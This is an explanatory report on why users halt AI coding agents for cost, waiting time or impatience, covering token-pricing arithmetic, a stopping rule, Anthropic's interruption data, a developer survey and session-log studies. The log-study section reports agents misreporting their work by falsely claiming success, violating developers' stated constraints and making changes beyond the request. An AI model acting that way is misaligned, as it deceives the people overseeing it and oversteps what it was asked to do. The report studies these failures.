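# Cost, waiting time and impatience as reasons to interrupt AI agents

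## Four reasons to stop an agent that has made no visible mistake

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a browser. At each step the model reads the record of the task so far, writes a short piece of text or code, and usually calls a tool, whose output is added to the record for the next step. Agents make restaurant reservations and sort customer-service requests, but their main use is programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of how customers use its Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of tool calls.

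A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it ends when the agent finishes or something stops it. A turn starts with a message from the user and ends when the agent stops or the user stops it, so a run may contain one turn or dozens. The median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasts about 45 seconds. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, analysed 4,265 sessions from their group's daily work with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The median turn in those sessions lasted 38 seconds, but the mean was 4.3 minutes because a few turns ran very long. One in a hundred took about 44 minutes or more.

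An interruption is a user's act of halting an agent while it is still working. Users often interrupt to correct an error they have seen, such as the agent editing the wrong file. They also interrupt when they have identified no error but are worried about the money, are close to the end of a subscription's allowance, have waited too long, or see no sign of progress. An interruption for any of these four reasons is a stop for cost or time, though the agent may well have made an error that the user hadn't noticed.

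The simplest reason is money. Providers price model use in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one. A user who pays by the token sees the charge for a small repair exceed $6, decides the repair isn't worth more, and stops the run. But the charge may have climbed because the agent was repeating a command that could never succeed. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending from the public issue trackers of open-source agent software, plus 47 related entries such as requests for spending controls. The largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, was retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing call. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the counts don't show how common such loops are, and two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the entries. Still, the reports show that a rising bill can be a sign of a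 malfunction.

A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee may stop an agent to save a limited usage allowance. For example, if only a tenth of the week's allowance remains on Thursday and an agent is halfway through a large cleanup of old code, the subscriber might stop it to keep the rest for an urgent repair, even if the cleanup is going well. But if the agent had used most of the allowance by repeatedly opening the same large files, a fault would have caused the shortage.

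Elapsed time is a more ambiguous signal. Suppose an agent starts a command, nothing appears on the screen for six minutes, and the user stops the agent. The command may be a slow set of tests that would have finished in the seventh minute, or a process waiting for keyboard input that will never come, and the two look the same to the user. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls and 85% of total tool time, so long silences come from a few slow commands.

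Apparent lack of progress calls for the most interpretation. An agent that has opened the same three files for fifteen steps and changed nothing may be tracing a difficult bug or going in circles. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 software repairs four times. The more expensive attempts at a given repair contained markedly more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, though redundancy did not dominate every expensive run. Anthropic's classification of interruptions does not separate the two cases, since one category, with 17% of the total, covers Claude being "slow, hanging, or excessive".

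### Why each step costs more than the one before

A language model keeps no memory between calls. To continue a task, the agent software resends the whole record, called the context: the instructions, the model's earlier replies, every file it has opened and every test result. Each step adds to the context, so each call sends more than the last, and the total amount sent grows much faster than the number of steps.

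If an agent's context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a step, the agent reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 88,000 at the fortieth. For a starting size *C*, growth *g* and *n* steps, it reads *nC* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. Forty steps therefore take 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1.96 million tokens, and eighty take 800,000 + 6,320,000 = 7.12 million. Doubling the steps multiplies the reading by about 3.6, and the second forty steps account for 5.16 million tokens.

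The figures in the example are realistic. Zhu and colleagues found that the context grew by an average of about 1,700 tokens a step in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex, excluding the few steps at which it shrank. The median step in their logs re-read about 119,000 tokens, which the example reaches around step 55. When a context nears the model's limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and the context starts growing again from a smaller size. This happened at least once in about one session in ten.

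Providers soften the effect by charging less for text that they have already processed. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for developers, describes the mechanism. At each request the system looks for the longest opening stretch of the record that it has already stored (the cache), reads that stretch at a discount, and processes only the new material at the end. Anthropic's *Pricing*, in its version of December 2026, sets the charge for storing new text at 1.25 times the ordinary input price and the charge for reading it back at a tenth of that price on most models. On Claude Opus 5.5 the reading charge is a twentieth, and on Claude Fable 5.2 a fortieth. Applied to the worked example at Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million tokens, and leaving out the text that the model writes, the discounts give these totals:

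| Steps | Tokens read | No discount | Re-reading at a tenth | Re-reading at a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.96 million | $7.84 | $1.19 | $0.81 |
| 80 | 7.12 million | $28.48 | $3.62 | $2.23 |

The discount removes most of the bill and slows its growth, so doubling the steps now multiplies the cost by about 3.0 or 2.7 instead of 3.6. Re-reading still made up 59.5% of actual spending in the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, against 29.2% for new input and 11.2% for the model's own output. They assumed that re-reading is charged at a tenth of the normal price. If that charge were halved and other prices stayed the same, re-reading's share would fall to about 42%.

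The discount also has a time limit, which matters to anyone who halts an agent to think. By default, Anthropic's stored copy expires after five minutes without use. In the worked example, a user who halts the run at step 80 and resumes ten minutes later pays about 84 cents to store the 168,000-token context again, whereas reading it in an immediate next step would have cost about 3 cents. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such pauses by users accounted for at most 12.8% of the total cost in their logs.

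None of this is easy to foresee when a run begins. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of four attempts at the same repair typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and up to thirty times as much in extreme cases. When they asked the agents to estimate their own token use before starting, the estimates were systematically too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. Users therefore learn what a run costs while it is under way, and have to decide partway through whether it is worth the money.

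### A rule for when to stop

Suppose that a finished task is worth $40 to the user, and that letting the agent work for another ten minutes costs $3 in tokens and $5 in attention. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance *p* that the agent finishes in those ten minutes satisfies *p* × $40 > $3 + $5, which means *p* must exceed 20%. A user should therefore wait if they think the chance is one in three, but stop if they think it is one in ten.

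The $3 is plausible. The average step in the sessions of Zhu and colleagues cost 11 cents and took about 28 seconds, so ten minutes of uninterrupted work comes to some 21 steps and $2.30. The $5 assumes that the user's time costs $60 an hour and that half of it goes to watching the agent. The $5 affects the threshold more than the $3 does. If the user does other work and ignores the agent, the threshold drops to 3/40, or 7.5%, so some runs that were not worth continuing under supervision become worth continuing without it. For a subscriber who pays nothing extra per token, the $3 represents whatever else the same allowance could have done before it renews.

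Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, use a similar formula to evaluate automatic stopping. The utility of a stopped run is the value of a solved task, if the submitted work is correct, minus the cost incurred before it stopped. The formula has no term for attention because nobody waits for the agent in their experiments. Since the value of a solved task differs between users, they report cost and success separately instead of choosing one value.

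The rule above can give the wrong answer because it looks only one block ahead. Suppose the agent has just started a test suite that takes fifteen minutes. The agent has a 10% chance of finishing within the next ten minutes and, if it is still working then, an 80% chance of finishing in the ten minutes after that. Based on the first block alone, the user should stop the run, because a 10% chance of $40 is worth $4 and the block costs $8. Over both blocks, the chance of success is 82%, worth $32.80, and the expected cost is $15.20, so the user should wait.

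Under the rule, an abandoned run also has no salvage value. But half-finished work is often worth something, for example when the agent has located a bug but not fixed it. If the user would keep $10 worth of useful findings whether the agent stopped now or continued and failed to finish, success would add only $30 and the threshold would rise from 20% to 27%, making early stopping more attractive. If the partial work were worthless now but valuable in ten minutes, salvage value would make stopping now less attractive.

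The calculation leaves out money already spent, which economists call a sunk cost because no present decision can recover it. A user who has spent $25 on the $40 task faces the same choice about the next ten minutes as a user who has spent $2, provided that the chance of success and the cost of those minutes are the same. Ignoring sunk costs keeps a user from continuing a hopeless run to avoid wasting the $25, or from halting a run that is about to succeed because $25 already seems too much for the task.

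Time and money already spent still matter indirectly, as evidence about the chance of success. Suppose 70 of 100 similar runs would succeed if left alone. After half an hour, 60 of those 70 have finished, while the 30 that will fail are all still going. Only 10 of the 40 remaining runs will succeed, so a run still going now has a 25% chance of success, down from 70% at the start, and the user has learned only that it has not finished. According to the summary of research in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), agents also spend more on failed attempts than on successful ones. Much of the extra spending goes to reopening the same files, retrying failed calls and continuing after a correct solution is in place. Bai and colleagues found that their models generally used more tokens on the 100 repairs that no model solved than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference ranged from under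 half a million tokens for GPT-5 to about two million for Kimi-K2, so the same token use is stronger evidence of trouble with some models than with others.

A long history also makes the next ten minutes more expensive, because each new step re-reads a larger context. The $3 in the example is the price at one moment of the run, and the threshold gradually rises as the run goes on, even if nothing else changes.

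### Catches and false stops

To judge whether stops for cost or time help, we need to know what the stopped runs would have produced. A stop is a catch if the run would have failed when left alone, and a false stop if it would have succeeded. "Left alone" means that the agent continues under its normal settings until it ends the run itself or reaches a limit that would have applied anyway.

This test measures whether a high bill, a long wait or an apparent standstill is a sign that a run is going wrong, not whether the user decided well. Stopping a run that would have succeeded with another $60 of tokens counts as a false stop, even though it was the right decision if the task was worth only $40. A user may also stop a promising run on a whim and happen to catch a failure.

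Ordinary usage data cannot show whether a halted run would have succeeded, because the log ends at the halt. If the user rephrases the request and gets a good result, that result comes from a new run with better instructions. Repeating the identical request does not answer the question either, because agents vary so much from one attempt to the next. Many repetitions would give a success rate for the task, but not the outcome the halted run would have had. The runs that users left alone cannot stand in for the halted ones either. If 75% of the undisturbed runs succeed, the share among the halted ones would probably have been lower, because users presumably halt the runs that look worst. How much lower depends on how good users' judgement is, which is itself unknown.

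Researchers get round the problem by controlling the stop themselves. Yang and colleagues let agents finish, then replayed the recorded commands and scored the work after each one, which gives the results both at an earlier stop and at the end. The comparison holds as long as the stopping rule changes nothing before the stop and the replay reproduces the original states. Another method is to run agents with and without an enforced limit, as in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), whose main model solved 73.5% of its tasks without one. Both methods rely on programming tasks with hidden tests that determine success, and both study stops made by a fixed rule. To learn the same about stops made by people, a vendor would have to let a copy of each halted run continue out of sight and score its result. Anthropic's analysis instead had Claude infer the reasons for interruptions from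 the session up to that point, and privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the sessions by hand.

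## Half a million interruptions in Claude Code

For its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic drew a sample of 500,000 interruptions by users and another of 500,000 turns that Claude had completed. Both came from interactive sessions, in which a person types requests and can follow the agent's work on screen, and the data run from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude read each interruption along with the surrounding part of the session, described why the user had halted it, and grouped similar descriptions. The researchers then merged some closely related groups by hand and edited their names. They published five common reasons:

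| Reason for the interruption, as Claude inferred it | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing the code | 7% |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

None of the five reasons concerns money or a usage allowance. Together they account for 68% of the interruptions. Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive but does not describe the other 32%. Some of those may be interruptions that Claude could not explain, because the researchers let it opt out of each classification with an answer such as "not inferable" or "other". If the table lists the five largest groups, as the label "common reasons" suggests, a separate group for cost would account for at most about 5% of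 interruptions.

Cost may also play a part in the reasons the table lists. A subscriber with little allowance left who types "thanks, I'll finish this myself" would probably be counted among the 7% who had received enough help. Someone who would rather type one command than pay for another pass over a long context would be counted among the 7% who wanted to take the next step. In both cases the agent has made no error, but the user has decided that the rest of the run is not worth paying for. Only corrections and changed requirements, 37% of the total, clearly suggest a reason other than cost or time.

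### Slow, hanging or excessive

The 17% category combines three complaints with different causes, and Anthropic gives no separate figures for them.

"Hanging" suggests that a process has stopped responding and that waiting longer will not help. Claude may not be able to tell from the log whether the process was stuck or just slow, because in both cases the log ends with a command that has returned no result. The user may not be able to tell from the screen either.

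"Slow" is the closest of the three to impatience. Whether a task seems slow depends on what the user expected. Forty seconds is slow for renaming a variable but fast for converting a project to another programming language. The delay may come from busy servers, an old laptop or a long test suite, none of which makes the finished work worse.

"Excessive" could mean that the agent wasted time and tokens by rerunning every test after changing a comment, or that it went beyond the request by rewriting a whole module when the user had asked for a one-line fix. If the user followed the stop with "only change the header", Claude might have classified the same behaviour as a correction.

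Apparent excess can also have a technical cause that users can't see. In an engineering post, Anthropic described a bug in Claude Code that kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. Claude kept working but had less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The altered requests also no longer matched the cached context, so they lost the caching discount. Anthropic believes this explains separate reports of usage limits draining faster than expected.

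The grouping method makes the category even less precise. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) gives advice on reading the output of Anthropic Insights, the tool the company's teams use for studies of this kind. The tool converts each of Claude's short descriptions into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the K-means algorithm then groups descriptions with similar numbers. "The agent was taking too long" and "the agent was doing too much" would probably get similar numbers, though their causes differ. Anthropic warns that one group can contain distinct behaviours, that one behaviour can be split across several groups, and that two passes over the same data produce different groupings. Some stops for elapsed time may therefore be missing from the 17%. If each of the three complaints made up a third of the category,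 which is only a guess, "slow" would account for just under 6% of interruptions.

### Inferring a reason from a silent stop

Some users type a reason when they interrupt the agent, such as "wrong file, look in the tests folder" or "why is this taking so long?" When a user types nothing, the only clues to their reason are what the agent was doing, how long it had been doing it, and what happened next in the session, if anything did.

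Suppose a user halts Claude six minutes into a test run and sends no further message. The user may have found Claude too slow, but may also have left for a meeting, noticed that the bug was already fixed, or seen that only 5% of the week's allowance remained. The log records elapsed time, but it normally includes the user's bill or remaining allowance only if somebody mentioned it. Claude is therefore likely to undercount stops for cost and to attribute some of them to slowness.

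Anthropic could in principle compare when users stopped Claude Code with its usage and billing records, but it describes no such comparison in the February study. It also does not specify whether the "surrounding" context that Claude read extends past the stop, which matters because the user's next action is often the best clue to the reason.

Anthropic's August guidance warns of a related weakness. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when it has little to go on, and will state it plainly. The guidance recommends an explicit "nothing notable" or "n/a" option. The February study included opt-out answers, but Anthropic did not publish how often Claude chose one for interruptions. If, for example, a fifth of the interruptions were silent and Claude attributed half of those to slowness, guesses would make up 10 of the 17 percentage points.

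Researchers would normally test such a classification by reading a few hundred transcripts and comparing their judgements with the model's, but Anthropic's privacy rules prevent this. Staff who use the tool for research see only the names, descriptions and sizes of the groups, and the tool discards any group with too few users or conversations. For the February study, the researchers checked Claude's classifications against internal data "where possible". An earlier manual test of the tool found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their assigned group, but it covered only conversation topics. Anthropic advises against citing that figure for judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and classifying the reason for a stop often requires such a judgement.

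In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research teams used the tool to study their own questions. The company reported that the results were sensitive to how a question was worded, and that mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Staff withheld the answers to one question from a team at Oxford because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading groups.

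Public logs would let anyone read sessions one by one and check why users interrupted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their records. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. The team used language models, tested against human labels, to sort users' messages into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. It left interruptions out of this scheme, so the reasons for them remain unsorted.

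### How many turns end this way

In Anthropic's data, users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. If 17% of the interruptions in both groups happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, new users would stop it for these reasons in 0.85% of turns, or about one in 118, and experienced users in 1.53%, or about one in 65. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so a new user would make such a stop about once in 29 sessions and an experienced user about once in 16.

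The assumption of a constant 17% may well be wrong, because Anthropic published one figure for all users. Experienced users more often let Claude act without asking permission. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by the 750th. Longer unbroken stretches of work give experienced users more time to lose patience, which would raise the 17%, but they have also learned how long a test suite takes, which would lower it. If the figure were 10% among experienced users, such stops would occur in 0.9% of their turns, hardly more often than among new users, and nearly all of the rise in interruptions would have other causes. Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to users switching from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something needs redirecting.

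The interruption rate is somewhat lower in the public logs. Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code turns, depending on how much of the committed code the agent had written. The rate held steady over the months they observed, up to September 2026. Applying the 17% share to their figures gives 0.6% to 0.9% of turns. Users let the turn finish and then objected to the result after roughly 46% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted.

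Waiting is a small burden when turns are short, and most are. Anthropic's median turn lasted 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, peaked at over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Other datasets cover the range between these figures, including the logs of Zhu and colleagues and Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses telemetry from companies that use Jellyfish to track their software teams' output.

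| Source | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 s | – | – | – | over 45 min |
| Baumann and colleagues | 20 s | under 1.5 min | – | – | 55 min |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 min | – | 8 min | 27 min | 94 min |
| Zhu and colleagues | 38 s | – | – | 44 min | – |

The sources differ in their users and methods. For instance, Jellyfish counts in whole minutes with a minimum of one, so its median is probably too high. The share of turns long enough to try a user's patience depends on how long users are willing to wait. Fewer than one turn in ten lasts 90 seconds in the data of Baumann and colleagues, and one in twenty lasts eight minutes in Jellyfish's.

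The great majority of stops for slowness, hanging or excess must come within the first 45 minutes of a turn. Such stops end an estimated 0.85% to 1.53% of the turns in Anthropic's data, while only about 0.1% of turns last longer than 45 minutes. Even if all of those longer turns had ended in such a stop, they would account for at most 12% of the stops.

For shorter thresholds the calculation is rough because it has to mix datasets. If all the stops in this category fell in turns of more than eight minutes, users would have cut short between 17% and 31% of those turns for this reason alone. That seems high for turns that users often leave unattended, so many of the stops probably came within the first few minutes. Users can notice excess within seconds, for example when the agent announces a plan to rewrite twelve files. The time before each interruption would answer the question, but Anthropic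 reports only the lengths of turns in general.

Those lengths also don't fully measure how long agents would have worked. A job that needed an hour counts as a four-minute turn if the user stopped it after four minutes, so the distribution reflects users' patience as well as the length of the work. This makes it harder to interpret the growth of the longest turns, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubted that better models were the only cause and suggested that heavy users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed relatively stable, so the typical wait hardly changed.

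People are also least active during the longest turns. Jellyfish Research estimated that in 83% of turns beyond the 99.9th percentile of length, a person was active for 30% or less of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Many long turns consist largely of waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test system, and another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing any output. A user who has gone to do something else has less reason to become impatient with either. Jellyfish's data do not show how often users stopped such agents, because the telemetry does not distinguish interruptions from messages that add context.

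### What happened after the stop

Anthropic's later releases do not update the table of reasons, and none of them examines whether halted runs would have succeeded. The June 2026 study comes closest, because Claude judged from each transcript how the session had ended. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Among sessions with errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or signs of user frustration, users who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19% of theirs, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

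This study counts a session as abandoned if it failed and no code was written. The user need not have interrupted the agent, since people can also give up after a finished turn. The definition also does not distinguish users who had seen an error from users who had waited too long. The result is compatible with the lower interruption rate among new users, because the June study rates knowledge of the task and the February study counts sessions with the product. An accountant using Claude Code for the first time may be an expert on the reconciliation rules that a script has to enforce. Users can also interrupt often but rarely abandon a session, if they stop the agent, correct it and let it continue.

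The outside studies from the 2026 pilot do not fill this gap either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations in April and May, but it studied how much time the agent saved users.

Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions in the public logs that their automated judge had rated lowest for success, at 2 to 15 points out of 100. Interruptions that ended the session before the agent could deliver anything useful were among the most common failures. The scoring makes this almost inevitable, since a session with no useful output must score badly whether the agent was stuck or a minute from finishing. These sessions do confirm that users sometimes interrupt an agent and don't continue the session.

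The dataset may also miss many of the users who gave up. It was collected by linking session records to saved changes in a project's code, and the paper cautions that its ratings describe only the sessions captured this way. The average rating was 73.2, but it would drop to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions, including unrecorded ones, had been abandoned without leaving a record and each of those counted as zero.

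## What developers say and what their session logs show

Users usually know why they stopped Claude, whereas Claude had to infer the reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how they delegate work, when they step in and what they think of the results. One question listed reasons for intervening while an agent works, and respondents could choose several.

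### Who answered the survey

Wu and colleagues recruited for five weeks in August and September 2026. They began with social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, which mostly reached people in North America. To reach other regions they added Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Respondents from either source could receive $6. The posts and referrals brought in 492 submissions and Prolific 91, and the researchers kept just over a third of the total:

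| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | – | 583 |
| Incomplete, duplicate, failed attention checks, self-declared bots and similar | 122 | 461 |
| Finished too quickly | 251 | 210 |
| Suspicious on manual review | 7 | 203 |

The median participant in a pilot took 24 minutes. Completion times among people recruited through posts and referrals fell into two clusters, so the researchers fitted a model with one distribution for quick responses and another for slow ones. A response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either, and the researchers dropped every response from these recruits that took less than 13 minutes. This removed two-thirds of the recruits' responses that had passed the earlier checks. The rule removed no Prolific responses, all of which had taken more than 12 minutes.

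The researchers acknowledge that they may have removed some honest quick answers and kept some fraudulent ones. One response they rejected by hand contained the phrase "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it.

The survey included only current users of coding agents, so it missed anyone who had given them up as too expensive or too slow. The sample is not representative of developers in general, and 64% of respondents live in the United States. The answers also depend on memory, since the questions covered the past month or the respondent's most recent typical month of work.

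### Reasons for stepping in

Most respondents (57%) said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Fewer intervened because the agent was about to modify files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

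The list also included excess time or budget. Wu and colleagues do not report how many respondents chose it, but they published a related comparison from which we can calculate the share. They asked at which points developers want an agent to pause and check in with them, and 196 people answered both questions. Among those who had intervened over excess time or budget, 63% wanted a check-in when time or token use exceeded expectations. Among everyone else, 20% did. The correlation between the two answers, a measure called phi, was 0.375. If excess time or budget was less common than the 65% for the top reason, only one table of whole numbers fits all three figures:

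| | Wanted a check-in on time or tokens | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had intervened over time or budget | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Had not chosen this reason | 32 | 126 | 158 |
| Total | 56 | 140 | 196 |

By this calculation, 38 of 196 respondents, or about 19%, intervened because of time or budget. The survey does not separate the two, so the share who intervened because of budget alone is unknown.

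The 19% is close to the 17% of interruptions that Anthropic attributed to Claude being slow, hanging or excessive, but it is a share of developers, not of interruptions. In the survey, someone who stopped an agent once in a month because it was slow counts as much as someone who does so every morning, while in Anthropic's figure people who interrupt more often count for more. The categories also differ, since a developer might tick "changed more than requested" for behaviour that Claude classified as excessive.

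### How strong the link is

Phi measures how closely two yes-or-no answers go together. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the table's four cells, from left to right and top to bottom, phi is *ad* − *bc* divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here that is (24 × 126 − 14 × 32) / √(38 × 158 × 56 × 140), or 2,576 / 6,861. Phi would be 0 if the same proportion of both groups had wanted a check-in, and 1 if the two answers had matched for every respondent. The maximum possible here is 0.78 because 56 people wanted the check-in and only 38 had intervened.

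The time and budget pair has a phi of 0.375, a moderate association and the strongest of the three that the researchers describe in detail. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.51, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. The other two have a phi of about 0.25, and one of them links stepping in over misunderstood tasks to wanting a check-in when instructions are ambiguous. The researchers tested 70 pairs of reasons and check-in preferences and found 14 significant links after correcting for the number of tests.

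The association does not show that running over time or budget makes developers want check-ins. Each person answered both questions on the same occasion, and a third factor could explain both answers. A freelancer who pays for their own tokens has reason to stop expensive runs and to want a warning about them, while an employee whose company pays may do neither. Some people also tick more boxes than others, which makes unrelated answers look connected. Wanting check-ins could also lead to interruptions, if developers who want a warning but don't get one watch the clock and stop the agent themselves. When the researchers analysed only the people from posts and referrals, some of the survey's links between interventions and check-ins were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

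The table also shows that more people want a warning (29%) than have stepped in over time or budget (19%). More than half of those who want one had not chosen time or budget as a reason for intervening. They may accept long or expensive runs as long as they know about them, or they may rarely have had an agent overrun. The researchers found no significant link for any pair involving repeated unsuccessful actions, so the survey does not link concern about time and budget to agents that keep repeating failed actions.

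### Cost matters before and after the run too

Only 9% of respondents said that cost and usage limits did not affect how they used agents. This is hard to reconcile with the 19% unless cost and limits mostly affect decisions other than whether to interrupt, as several answers suggest. When choosing a model, 73% match it to the difficulty of the task, and 41% use different models for different stages, such as planning and writing code. Using different models by stage is more common among people on free plans (57%) than among others (31%). Many respondents also work without an agent, 59% when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

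In the survey, 39% of respondents said they often hit a usage limit before completing a task. If the provider's limit stops the agent, the user hasn't interrupted it, so the event doesn't appear in the survey's list of reasons or in a count of interruptions.

Developers also judge cost by what they get for it. Most respondents (76%) agreed that agents were worth their monetary cost. For 11 of the 12 problems Wu and colleagues examined, respondents who ran into the problem more often were less likely to think agents worth the money. For instance, the rank correlation between perceived worth and how often respondents received plausible but incorrect output was −0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of the ten kinds of supervision work they examined, which included reviewing unfamiliar code, only one was linked to lower perceived worth. Respondents who found supervision exhausting were generally no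 less satisfied with the price.

The finding suggests that complaints about cost are partly complaints about errors. In terms of the stopping rule, a developer who has received many wrong answers expects a lower chance of success from the next ten minutes, so the same $3 seems less worth spending. That developer might stop a run "because of the budget" when the real reason is distrust from earlier runs. But the correlations are weak, and the 12 problems may not all be errors, since the researchers discuss usage limits and lost context under the same heading.

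### Looking for the same reasons in logs

Session logs don't depend on developers' memory. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Developers had saved about 14,800 of these as text files with a tool called SpecStory and published them with their code. The rest came from the April release of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection, so the two studies overlap.

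Tang and colleagues looked for what they call misalignment, meaning a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent in writing. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and list such episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass discarded any claim that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896 candidates. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled the form that each one took:

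| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated a constraint that the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming success | 22.6% |
| Produced faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.9% |
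| Other | 0.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. No label covers slowness or money. The closest label, for agents that did more than the developer had asked, covers about 1,640 episodes and concerns unwanted changes rather than wasted time. A typical case is an agent that edits code when the developer had only asked a question. Other needless work falls under other labels. For example, the labelling instructions count an over-engineered solution as a misreading of the developer's wishes. The researchers also report a "cost" for each episode, meaning the developer's lost effort and trust or damage to the project, not money spent.

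The "other" group contains only about 55 episodes, so even if all of them were complaints about waiting, such complaints would be very rare in this dataset. They are rare because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to record only departures from what the developer had instructed or intended. This excludes cases where the agent does exactly what the developer asked but takes forty minutes.

Some stops for cost or time probably ended up among the discarded candidates. About 13% of these, or roughly 1,800, were cases where the first pass had attributed unfinished work to the agent although the session had ended early. The instructions for the second pass listed the usual causes as a developer ending the session, a limit on tokens or turns, and a platform timeout. Discarding these cases made sense for a study of misalignment, because an unfinished task doesn't prove that the agent was at fault, but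 it also removed cases in which a developer may have run out of patience or allowance. The 1,800 are not an estimate of such stops, since they mix several causes and include only sessions that the first pass had flagged.

Baumann and colleagues can count interruptions directly because Claude Code adds a fixed line to the log whenever a user halts a request. The line does not include the user's reason, but the rest of the log can make it easy to guess. In one example, a developer asked for a change to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The developer stopped it and sent the original request again, word for word.

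None of the team's categories for ordinary messages fits complaints about waiting, since "This is taking too long" is not quite a correction, a rejection or a report of failure. The model that sorted the messages chose the right label for 67 of 100 hand-labelled messages, so it might well label such a complaint a correction or a rejection.

The logs show what the agent was doing just before a developer interrupted it. Claude Code can draw up a plan before it changes any files, and the step that ends planning accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls in the collection but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as developers redirecting the agent before it changes the code. A developer might also decide that the plan would cost too much. Either way, stopping at this point wastes little work, because the agent has yet to do most of it.

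Their cost estimates offer another indirect test. The median cost was $2.71 per 100 lines when the agent wrote almost all of the committed code, and $0.92 when developer and agent shared the writing. If money drove many interruptions, we might expect users to interrupt more often in the expensive sessions, but the team describes the interruption rate as stable across these ways of working. The test is weak because the estimates use list prices, which a subscriber on a flat fee doesn't pay, and because a high cost per line need not mean a high cost per turn.

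### Why silent stops go missing

A method that finds breakdowns through users' objections is more likely to miss interruptions over cost or waiting time than interruptions over errors. Developers who want the agent to fix a mistake have to say what it is, while those who have run out of patience have nothing to explain. Those who are short of usage allowance also have a reason not to send another message, because the agent would use up more of it by re-reading the whole context to answer.

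In an invented example, users halt 100 runs, 60 because of an error and 40 because of cost or time. If 45 of the first group type a correction and 8 of the second type a complaint, the log contains 53 messages to classify. A complaint such as "Why are you still running tests?" reads like an objection to the agent's method, so the model might label six of the eight complaints as errors. Cost or time would then seem to explain 2 of 53 stops, or 4%, when the true share is 40%. Missing complaints and mislabeled ones both lower the estimate. Tang and colleagues acknowledge a similar imbalance in their own categories, since developers tend to protest when an agent ignores an instruction but may quietly fix a small coding mistake themselves.

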